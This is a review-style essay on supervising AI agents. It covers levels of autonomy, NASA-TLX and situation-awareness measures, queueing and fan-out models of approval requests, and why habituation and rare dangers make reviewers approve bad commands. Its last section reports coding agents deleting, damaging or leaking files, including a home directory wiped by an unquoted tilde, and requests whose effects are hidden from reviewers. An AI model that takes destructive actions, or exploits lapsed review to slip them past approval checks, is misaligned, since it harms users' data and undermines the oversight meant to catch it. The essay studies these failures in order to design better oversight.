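# The autonomy trade-off in human-AI teaming: approval requests, workload and awareness

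## Levels of autonomy, workload and situation awareness

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system share a task and depend on each other to finish it. The team's designers must decide how much the system may do before it stops and asks a person. A system's level of autonomy is how much of a task it decides and carries out without a person. Older research, much of it on aircraft and industrial plants, uses "level of automation" for the same scale.

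A programmer might ask a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a computer, to find out why a payment service fails its tests. The programmer can set the agent to show each command and wait for permission before running it. Each such pause is an approval request. There might be forty in an hour, most for harmless steps such as listing the files in a folder, and the programmer answers them while trying to do something else. The requests give the programmer a chance to stop each bad command, but they take up time, and a person who has approved thirty-nine may not read the fortieth. The programmer can instead let the agent run alone and come back to a finished repair. This frees the hour, but if the work goes wrong, the programmer may find a damaged database and a very long log, and have little idea of what happened.

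The claim that low autonomy both increases supervisors' workload and reduces their awareness of the work is a hypothesis, and several experiments find that asking for consent does little harm or even helps. Testing it requires a scale of autonomy and measures of the supervisor's workload and awareness. The scale has caused more argument than the measures.

### The ten levels

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. Much of this is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. For example, an operator might program an arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, then press a button and watch. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later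 textbook, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The levels, paraphrased, are as follows.

| Level | Division of work | Form of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore | |
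| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Management by exception (veto) |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | Management by exception (reversal) |
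| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | |

For approval requests, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, where management by consent gives way to management by exception. Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes or reverses the action, so a command can run while the programmer is away instead of waiting for approval. Level 7 counts as management by exception only where someone can undo the action. From level 8 upwards, a person may never learn that the system acted.

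The lower levels of the scale differ in who chooses and who starts the action, whereas levels 7 to 10 differ mostly in what the person is told about it afterwards. A single number therefore combines authority with information, and two systems can be far apart on the scale even though the person has equally little power over both.

### Four stages of a task

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model that divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and gives each stage its own level of automation. They meant it to help designers choose what to automate. A designer would judge each choice first by its effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

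A system can have high autonomy at one stage and low autonomy at another. The coding agent that asks before each command has high autonomy at the first three stages, since it reads the files and error logs, infers a cause and chooses a single command to propose. Its autonomy is low only at the action stage, because nothing runs until the programmer presses a key. An ordinary script that installs software on a company's servers is nearly the opposite. A person gathers the facts, diagnoses the need and decides what to do, and the script then performs two hundred steps without pausing. It would be hard to say which of the two is more autonomous overall, and the answer would not be very useful.

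Which stages of a task the machine takes over matters a good deal for the person, though. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, concluded that AI which helps people gather and understand information is the least likely to cause the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people take over slowly or poorly after the machine has been doing the work. AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, is the most likely to cause it. Systems at the same level of autonomy can also differ in what they control and for how long. The committee mentions a system in US fighter aircraft that takes over flight control without anyone's permission when it detects an imminent collision with the ground, but controls the aircraft only in that emergency.

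### Objections to the scales

Some researchers reject level scales altogether, whether there is one scale or four. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that these scales encourage designers to treat people and machines as interchangeable. Moving a subtask from the person to the machine changes the rest of the job, but a designer using such a scale assumes that it doesn't. When an agent takes over writing code, the programmer switches to reviewing the agent's code, and the two depend on each other in new ways.

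Bradshaw and colleagues also denied that the levels form a dependable order. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control, and a machine can have much of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Failure would have been so expensive that a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. A machine can also have more freedom than its abilities justify. Bradshaw and colleagues could point to a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force had urged the department to abandon its debate over definitions of levels because a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and each can have its own division of labour between person and computer.

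Kaber and Endsley, who had built and tested level scales, replied in 2018. According to the National Academies' summary, they argued that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing the ways a person and a machine can share a function. Experimenters can use the scales to vary that sharing systematically and measure the effects on people. They also argued that the scales don't require a fixed level, so a system can move between levels during the work, and that a designer has to decide who does what with or without a scale.

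To make the scales less vague, Kaber proposed describing how people actually respond at each level, in normal and abnormal conditions, and building design frameworks from those descriptions. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) restates this proposal, using the driving levels that car makers use as a worked example. Endsley kept the levels but gave them a smaller part in a broader model of oversight, which also covers the interface and how people allocate attention. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* therefore considers the level of autonomy alongside which function to automate and when.

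These replies answer the complaint that levels are rigid, but they only partly answer the substitution complaint. A scale can record who does what without implying that the person's remaining work is unchanged, but designers who want to know what that work will be like also need evidence that the level predicts it. The critics have a stronger case about that evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, re-examined the 18 studies in the main meta-analysis of the subject and found that only four had used participants other than students. They considered those four together with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, and saw little sign of the predicted effects on performance, workload or awareness. In their own experiment, awareness rose with the level of automation, the opposite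 of what the theory predicts.

Five studies are weak evidence for a rejection. Their comparison also counts any result that is not statistically significant as zero, and a small experiment with scarce experts can easily miss a real effect. But these limitations give the scales little support, since they leave the prediction untested in the settings where it matters most. Practical experience is also evidence against rigid levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that initially wrote a strict hierarchy of levels into their policies for pilots. Several airlines dropped it because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations.

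Sheridan did not defend his scale as a design tool. According to the textbook account, the levels in the 1978 report were never meant to guide design. In the 2018 exchange, excerpted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he wrote that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". A level therefore describes who may act adequately enough, but it is a poor substitute for measuring how busy or well informed the person is.

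### A scale for AI agents

Level scales have nevertheless returned with AI agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the user's role:

- **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work. The agent helps on demand, and carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them.
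- **Collaborator.** User and agent both plan and do parts of the task, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and acts over long stretches, and asks the user for preferences, expertise and direction.
- **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it cannot proceed alone: it has reached a failure it cannot resolve, it needs a password, or it is about to take a consequential action that needs the user's consent.
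- **Observer.** The agent never asks. The user can read its activity logs and has a single control, an emergency off-switch.

The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, and an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

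"Approver" here means the second-highest level of autonomy, at which the user approves a few chosen actions and the agent does everything else without asking. The programmer who approves all forty commands is also an approver in the ordinary sense, but that programmer's agent has low autonomy by the essay's definition. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the approver's agent is at level 5 for the chosen actions and somewhere above it for the rest. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to keep a disengaged approver from approving requests without reviewing them.

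Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* uses the older term "management by exception" more loosely, for the top level of a six-level scale, where a system assigns work to many agents and a person steps in mostly when something goes wrong. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, by contrast, the person learns of each action in time to stop it.

### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and time. Experimenters usually measure it in one of three ways.

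The commonest is a rating scale, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task the participant rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. The participant then goes through the fifteen possible pairs of these and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a participant picks an item is its weight *w*, from 0 to 5, and the weights sum to 15. With *r* for the ratings, the score is

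workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many experimenters skip the weights and take the plain average of the six ratings, so two studies that both report "NASA-TLX" may not be reporting the same quantity. Suppose the programmer rates time pressure at 80, frustration at 70 and everything else at 20. The plain average is about 38, but if time pressure has a weight of 5 and frustration a weight of 4, the weighted score is about 53.

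Another method is to give participants a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and record how slowly they respond and how often they miss the light. A person whose main task takes up most of their attention should have little left for the light. This method does not rely on participants' opinions of their own effort, but the secondary task adds its own demands and can disturb the work under study.

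The experimenter can also record how long requests occupy the programmer. Forty approval requests at fifteen seconds each take ten minutes, or a sixth of the programmer's hour. This figure is simple to collect but easy to misread, because it leaves out the time the programmer needs to resume the interrupted work and the strain of watching a silent agent for signs of trouble. A supervisor watching such an agent may handle no requests and still report high mental demand.

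### Measuring situation awareness

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation (perception), understanding it (comprehension), and anticipating what comes next (projection). The programmer reaches perception on noticing that the agent has edited a configuration file, comprehension on realising that the tests now run against the live customer database, and projection on seeing that the next clean-up command will therefore delete real records. Someone may well have perception without the other two levels, and an approval request that displays only the text of a command supports little beyond perception.

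A supervisor has to be aware of the agent as well as the task. The National Academies say that people overseeing an AI system must know, among other things, its status, its current and projected performance and the information it holds. They also cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies, in various fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. That is good reason to take the concept seriously, although the count excludes any studies that looked for the link and did not find it.

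Experimenters commonly measure awareness by freezing the task. In Endsley's version, which uses a simulator, the simulation stops at an unpredictable moment, the displays go blank, and the participant answers questions at all three levels. For the coding agent, the questions might be which files it has changed, why the last test failed, and what it is likely to do next. The experimenter scores the answers against the true state of the simulation at that moment. This method interrupts the work, and it tests what people remember, whereas a good supervisor may rely on knowing where to look. A variant therefore leaves the displays visible and records how quickly people answer.

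Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier but yields weaker evidence. A participant who never noticed the edited configuration file has no reason to give a lower rating because of it. The rating reflects confidence, and the outcome can influence ratings given after the task. One widely used questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, has a further flaw for studies of approval requests. It calculates awareness as the participant's understanding minus the amount by which demands on their attention exceed the supply, so the score falls whenever demand rises, even if understanding stays the same. An experiment that used it to show that frequent requests raise workload and reduce awareness could be counting one effect twice.

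### What "low autonomy" runs together

These measures show how imprecise the original claim is. "Low autonomy" can refer to who decides, how often the system interrupts the person, or how much information each request contains. These can vary separately, but they occur together in the scene with the coding agent, where the programmer decides everything, forty times an hour, based on one line of text each time.

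Suppose the agent instead investigates the fault without changing anything, then makes a single request that states the cause it has found, the three files it proposes to edit and the tests it will run afterwards. The programmer still decides, and this is still management by consent, but the agent interrupts once instead of forty times and its one request carries far more information. Or suppose the agent asks for nothing and sends a progress message every five minutes. Its autonomy is high, but it interrupts the programmer twelve times an hour without asking for a decision.

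Feng and colleagues' scale also shows that lower autonomy does not simply mean more frequent contact. They place the most frequent and richest communication at the second-lowest level of autonomy, where the user is a collaborator. At the lowest level, where the user is an operator, the agent largely stays in the background until the user calls on it. They also separate levels by what a request contains. For example, the agent asks a user acting as a consultant what they want from the final report, but when the user is an approver, it picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

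Whether the person or the system decides may affect the person's situation awareness more than their workload. Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and the time spent under automatic control. According to the National Academies committee, the level mainly affected situation awareness and the time mainly affected workload. The committee separately considers how specific the person's instructions must be. Choosing a preset routine or stating a goal takes less work than programming every parameter of a task, but may leave the person less aware of what the system is doing.

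An experiment that compares an agent that asks before every command with one that acts without asking simultaneously changes who decides, how often the person is interrupted and what information the person receives. If workload is higher with the agent that asks, the interruptions alone could explain it, and a design that still required the person's consent but asked for it less often might remove most of the extra workload.

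## How approval requests add to workload

Handling an approval request takes longer than pressing a key. Suppose the programmer is writing a design document while the coding agent repairs the payment service, and the agent asks permission to delete a folder of old test results.

### The steps of one request

The programmer first has to notice the request, which may take a second, or half an hour if another window covers it. The programmer then leaves the document, perhaps in mid-sentence, and tries to recall what the agent was doing and why it might need to delete the folder. Deciding whether to approve the request may mean opening the folder to see what it holds. After answering, the programmer returns to the document and has to find the right place and remember what they were about to write.

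An approval request delays the agent and the programmer for different periods. The agent is idle from when it asks until it gets an answer. The programmer loses time from when they notice the request until they are properly back at work on the document, some time after answering. A log of when each request appeared and was answered therefore measures the agent's wait, but it doesn't accurately measure the programmer's lost time. It includes the time before the programmer noticed the request and omits the time they took to get back to work after answering.

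Even an interruption of a few seconds can cause errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a computer task whose steps had to follow a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people did the wrong step next, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Response times rose by less. A quick approval request may therefore cause a mistake in the programmer's own work, which measuring how long the request took would not reveal.

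Recalling what the agent was doing is harder to measure. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people supervising several simulated drones and called this step cognitive reorientation. Their software recorded when a person turned to a drone and when the person sent it a command, but it could not detect when the person understood the drone's situation. They expected reorientation to be quicker for people who had kept better track of the drones. If so, awareness affects workload, because the same request takes longer to answer when the person has lost track of what the agent was doing.

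### Utilisation and waiting

The simplest measure of the load is utilisation, the share of a supervisor's time that requests take up:

utilisation = requests per minute × minutes to handle each request.

If one agent makes one request a minute and each takes 15 seconds to handle, utilisation is 1 × 0.25, or 25%. Three such agents bring it to 75%. The supervisor still has a quarter of their time free, but if the requests come at random, that time comes in stretches that average only 20 seconds, which is too short to make much progress on something like a design document.

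Random timing also makes the agents wait. Sometimes two requests arrive together and one has to queue, and this happens more often the busier the supervisor is. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. The mean time from request to answer is then

mean time to an answer = mean handling time / (1 − utilisation).

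With one agent this is 15 / 0.75, or 20 seconds. With three it is 15 / 0.25, or 60 seconds, of which 45 are spent waiting for the supervisor's attention. A fourth agent brings utilisation to 100%. The supervisor then has no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell, so the queue never settles to a stable average.

An agent that needs permission to continue cannot make another request while it waits for an answer. This model is flawed for such agents because it keeps the request rate constant however long the queue is. A better model gives each agent an average of one minute's work between receiving an answer and making its next request. The table compares the two models.

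| Agents | Supervisor busy, if requests keep coming | Mean time to an answer | Supervisor busy, if waiting agents stop | Mean time to an answer | Share of each agent's time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20 s | 20% | 15 s | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 30 s | 38% | 18 s | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 60 s | 55% | 22 s | 27% |
| 4 | 100% | no steady state | 69% | 27 s | 31% |
| 8 | over 100% | no steady state | 97% | 64 s | 52% |

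In the corrected model the queue cannot grow without limit, because there are never more requests outstanding than agents. Part of the burden appears instead as idle agents, which a company would miss if it counted only how many agents it was running. Doubling the number of agents from four to eight raises the average number at work only from about 2.8 to 3.9. This average can never pass four, since the supervisor can give at most four answers a minute and each answer allows one minute of work.

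Supervisors' performance probably suffers well before their utilisation reaches 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once utilisation passed 70%. That figure comes from other kinds of work and is a rough guide at best. The calculation is also very sensitive to the time supervisors spend reorienting and resuming, which nobody has measured. If this adds five seconds to each 15-second request, three agents fill 100% of the supervisor's time in the first model instead of 75%.

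### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers approach the same problem through fan-out, the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on performing acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction effort, which they usually treat as a time, is what the person must put in to get it going again. The share of the person's attention that one robot demands is then

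attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time),

and fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1.

Their illustration is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A coding agent that runs until it needs permission behaves much the same way, except that its designers chose where it must stop. If it works for a minute between requests and each request takes 15 seconds to handle, its fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1, or five. Five is exactly right if the requests are perfectly timed, because four agents work while the supervisor answers the fifth. With the random timing of the corrected queue, each of the five agents would spend about 36% of its time waiting, compared with 20% under perfect timing.

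The formula suggests that a person could supervise more agents if neglect time were longer or interaction effort were lower. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two are linked. A robot that took its orders as statements in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more time than the robot saved. An agent that bundles ten commands into one request has a similar problem if the bundle takes ten times as long to judge. Neglect time can also be misleading on its own. Slowing a robot down lets a person leave it alone for longer but doesn't make it more useful, and a slow coding agent likewise makes fewer requests per hour.

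Interaction effort is mostly thinking, which an observer cannot see. Olsen and Goodrich suggest gauging it with a secondary task, such as mental arithmetic. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can keep going, then calculate the effort from the formula. Olsen and Goodrich expect effort to rise with fan-out because each extra robot gives the person another state to remember, so a figure obtained with one robot would be too low for five.

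#### Adding the waits

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the original formula describes an ideal system in which people cause no delays. They added two kinds of waiting to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time here is the time a machine spends in a queue plus the time it needs attention without the person realising it. It excludes the time the person takes to decide, which is already part of interaction time. If each of the coding agent's requests went unnoticed for 15 seconds, its fan-out would fall from five to three (60 / 30 + 1).

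To measure the waits, the researchers had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. Each participant used one of four versions of the mission schedule. One was a table of text and another was a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommendations for avoiding them. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, an arrangement called management by exception. Each participant completed two half-hour missions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

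Unnoticed waits were the longest, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 seconds for the interaction itself. They made up 63% of all waiting in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out in the harder mission by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The 36% cut was for management by exception, so there was still waiting even when consent was not required.

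The version with recommendations is the closest to an agent that makes proposals, and it did badly in the harder mission. The recommendations were optional, but participants treated them as work to do. They fixated on the busy periods that the computer forecast and kept trying to perfect the schedule, while overlooking drones that needed their attention. Long queues formed late in the mission.

Each version had only three participants, so these comparisons are tentative, and Cummings and Mitchell say the small numbers limit how far the results generalise. The long unnoticed waits may also overstate the problem for approval requests. Some arose because a participant forgot to fire and left a drone circling, whereas an approval request can come with an alarm. The revised formula also penalises queues heavily, because while one drone waits in line, the supervisor is handling another, and that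 time already counts as interaction. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on capacity, not as a prediction of the exact number of vehicles a person can control.

More recent work tries to replace neglect time. A doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), finds older fan-out models too optimistic, partly because neglect time combines the robot's abilities with the person's behavior. Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed that users who distrusted a robot stepped in long before it needed help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than those based on neglect time. For the coding agent, this means that the number of requests may be a poor measure of how often a nervous programmer checks on it.

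### Prompts at three speeds

According to the formulas, more frequent requests make supervisors busier. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* by varying how often a computer prompted people to consider a new plan. Participants supervised a simulated network of different types of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. An automated planner proposed tasks for the vehicles. It could produce a new plan within seconds, but the experimenters had it prompt participants only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. At each prompt, a button turned green and an alert sounded. Pressing the button showed the proposed plan beside the current one, and the participant could accept it, reject it or try to change it. Participants could also request a new plan at any time.

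While a prompt went unanswered, the vehicles kept following the last plan the person had approved and could swap tasks among themselves. Because slow answers left no vehicles idle, the experiment comes close to isolating how much attention the prompts took.

Faster prompting raised workload, measured as the percentage of time participants were busy, and the vehicles performed worse. This is good evidence that the rate of requests matters even when the person can safely ignore them. About 35% of participants also said in surveys that the planner frustrated them.

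Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, report that at least a third of participants ignored the set intervals, and that people generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before looking for a new plan. Participants who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own were busier than those who went along with the planner, and their vehicles did worse. Their extra load came from their own replanning, so fewer prompts would not have relieved it.

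The experimenters did not assign participants to follow or ignore the prompts, so the results do not establish that people should simply follow them. Participants with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner, and those with negative attitudes towards drones tended to perform poorly. People who cooperated may have been better at the task, or more at ease with it, to begin with.

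#### Letting people set the rate

In the follow-up, Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes. Participants could also switch the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute missions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. People used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions but tended to stay near the starting value, which suggests that defaults strongly influence people even when the setting is easy to change. The median interval over a mission was 30 seconds for those that began at 30, and about 93 seconds for those that began at 120.

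How often people actually looked at new plans did not, on average, differ significantly with the starting interval, and neither did the time they were busy or their own ratings of workload. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people regulate their workload. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the dial, so the conclusion depends on a comparison with the earlier study. Finding no significant difference among 29 people is also weak evidence that there was none.

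People found the fewest targets and spent the least time tracking them in missions that began with prompts every 30 seconds, although they were about as busy as in the other missions. The frequent prompts may have hurt performance by breaking people's concentration, even when people did not respond to them. That would fit the laboratory findings on brief interruptions, but the experiment did not test it.

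Missions that started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets, so the slowest rate was not best on every measure. Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, likewise report that more replanning led to more targets destroyed but poorer tracking. The right rate of requests therefore depends on which part of the job matters most, and a designer cannot determine it from the supervisor's workload.

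### When a request saves work

Some approval requests replace work rather than add to it. If the agent proposes a fix for the failing payment test, the programmer may well be able to check it more quickly than they could find the fault and write a fix themselves.

The saving depends on how often the proposals are good. Suppose that deciding unaided takes time *d*, checking a proposal takes time *c*, and a fraction *p* of proposals are good. When a proposal is bad, the programmer rejects it and has to start from the beginning, so the average time with proposals is

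*c* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

This is less than *d* whenever *c* is less than *pd*. If an unaided repair takes ten minutes and checking a proposal takes two, proposals save time on average as long as more than one in five is good. When four in five are good, the average repair time falls from ten minutes to four.

Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment gives some support to this. Participants dealt with a drone in difficulty faster when the computer recommended schedule changes, or fired unless they vetoed it, than when they had only the table or the timeline. But the recommendations also led them into schedule changes they might otherwise never have considered. If proposals create enough extra decisions, they can increase the total time spent even though each decision is quicker.

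The request to delete the old test results saves no time of this kind, because the programmer was never going to spend time on that folder. Without the request, the agent would have deleted it. The request should therefore be compared with acting without asking, as Rebensky and colleagues did in a test with four drones. By that comparison, requests save time only if they prevent mistakes that would take longer to repair than the requests take to answer. Suppose one command in 200 is harmful and each harmful command takes an hour to repair. A reviewer who catches all of them saves an average of 18 seconds per request, slightly more than the 15 seconds it takes to answer. If the reviewer catches only 70%, the saving drops to 12.6 seconds and the requests take more time than they save. Catch rates also tend to fall as requests repeat. Some mistakes, such as losing customers' records, are bad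 enough to justify the requests anyway, but only if the reviewer is still reading them.

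## Why repeated approval stops being careful review

An approval request protects the payment service only if the programmer refuses the bad commands. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that the reviewer stops, and it can fall during a session even if the commands get no harder to judge. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests repeat. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* used the term to describe users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, who click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at the requests.

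People pay less attention to approval requests partly because the requests look alike and partly because hardly any of them are dangerous. Some requests also don't show what a command will do, so even an attentive reader can approve a bad one. Long before coding agents existed, researchers studied the effects of repetition and rarity using security warnings and searches for objects in images.

### Repetition

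Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a stimulus at the first encounter and automatically compares later stimuli with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and takes in less of what is on the screen. Because this is not deliberate, people can habituate even when they fully intend to read every warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply as early as the second time people saw a warning.

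Vance and colleagues first showed people 260 warnings a day for five days while scanning their brains and tracking their eye movements. Attention fell during each day's session and only partly recovered overnight, so it also fell over the week.

Someone who recognises a warning at a glance may still respond to it correctly, so the researchers also tested behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these. Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55%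 at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the refusal rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

More than a third of these warnings listed a risky permission, so rarity cannot explain the decline. The students also saw few warnings, fewer than five per weekday on average, while the programmer may see forty in an hour.

Instead of becoming habituated, the students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms, because installing a risky app never had any bad consequences. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for the students whose warnings changed, yet those students kept refusing more often. This shows that a warning's appearance matters, but both groups may still have learned to discount the warnings. The programmer, too, expects the fortieth command to be harmless partly out of habit and partly as a reasonable inference from the first thirty-nine.

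Vance and colleagues also summarise a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that closely resembles the programmer's situation. People saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and when its message then changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who habituate to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, though the effect is weaker when the two look different. A programmer who dismisses chat and calendar pop-ups all day may therefore be partly habituated to approval requests before the agent makes one.

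### Rarity

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards. People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

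Signal detection theory offers two possible reasons for such misses. People may become worse at telling targets from other things, or they may demand more evidence before they report a target. The theory measures the ability to tell them apart as sensitivity, *d*′, and the evidence demanded as the criterion, *c*. In its standard form,

hit rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*),

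where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Suppose the programmer's sensitivity to dangerous commands is 3. With a neutral criterion of 0, the programmer catches 93% of dangerous commands and needlessly questions 7% of harmless ones. If the criterion rises to 1, the programmer catches only 69% but questions just 0.6% of harmless commands. At forty commands an hour, needless questions drop from nearly three an hour to one every four hours. The programmer's judgment is as good as before, and work goes more smoothly, but nearly a third of dangerous commands now get through.

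Laboratory studies point to this kind of shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) showed no reliable change. The average shift in criterion may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

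Raising the criterion is often sensible. If π is the share of commands that are dangerous, the criterion that minimises the expected cost of errors is

*c* = ln[ (1 − π)/π × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss ] / *d*′.

If one command in 100 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, this comes to about 1.5, even higher than in the example. A criterion of 0 is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Losing a customer database is surely far more than 99 times as bad as spending half a minute questioning a harmless command, so the programmer should not let the criterion rise. But the programmer loses time to needless questions every hour and may never experience the consequences of a miss.

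These results come from studies in which people looked for objects in pictures, so applying them to reading commands is an inference. The effect may also differ in size. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they had answered correctly, and they warn that such studies may overstate the effect in workplaces without that feedback. The programmer gets partial feedback, since harmless commands usually work at once, while the damage from a bad one may appear much later.

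Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many misses are hasty answers that people correct if given the chance. A programmer who approves a deletion too quickly may also realise the mistake a second later, but by then the command may have run.

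### Requests that hide their consequences

Reading a request closely is of limited use if the request leaves out what matters. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command executes whatever code the file contains, and the prompt shows none of it. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't put the name in quotation marks. On many systems an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead, and a reviewer would have had to notice the missing quotation marks to prevent it.

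Both examples come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports about coding agents. The reports describe agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or flaws that could let them do so. They date from February 2024 to March 2026, cover 13 agent products, and come mostly from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

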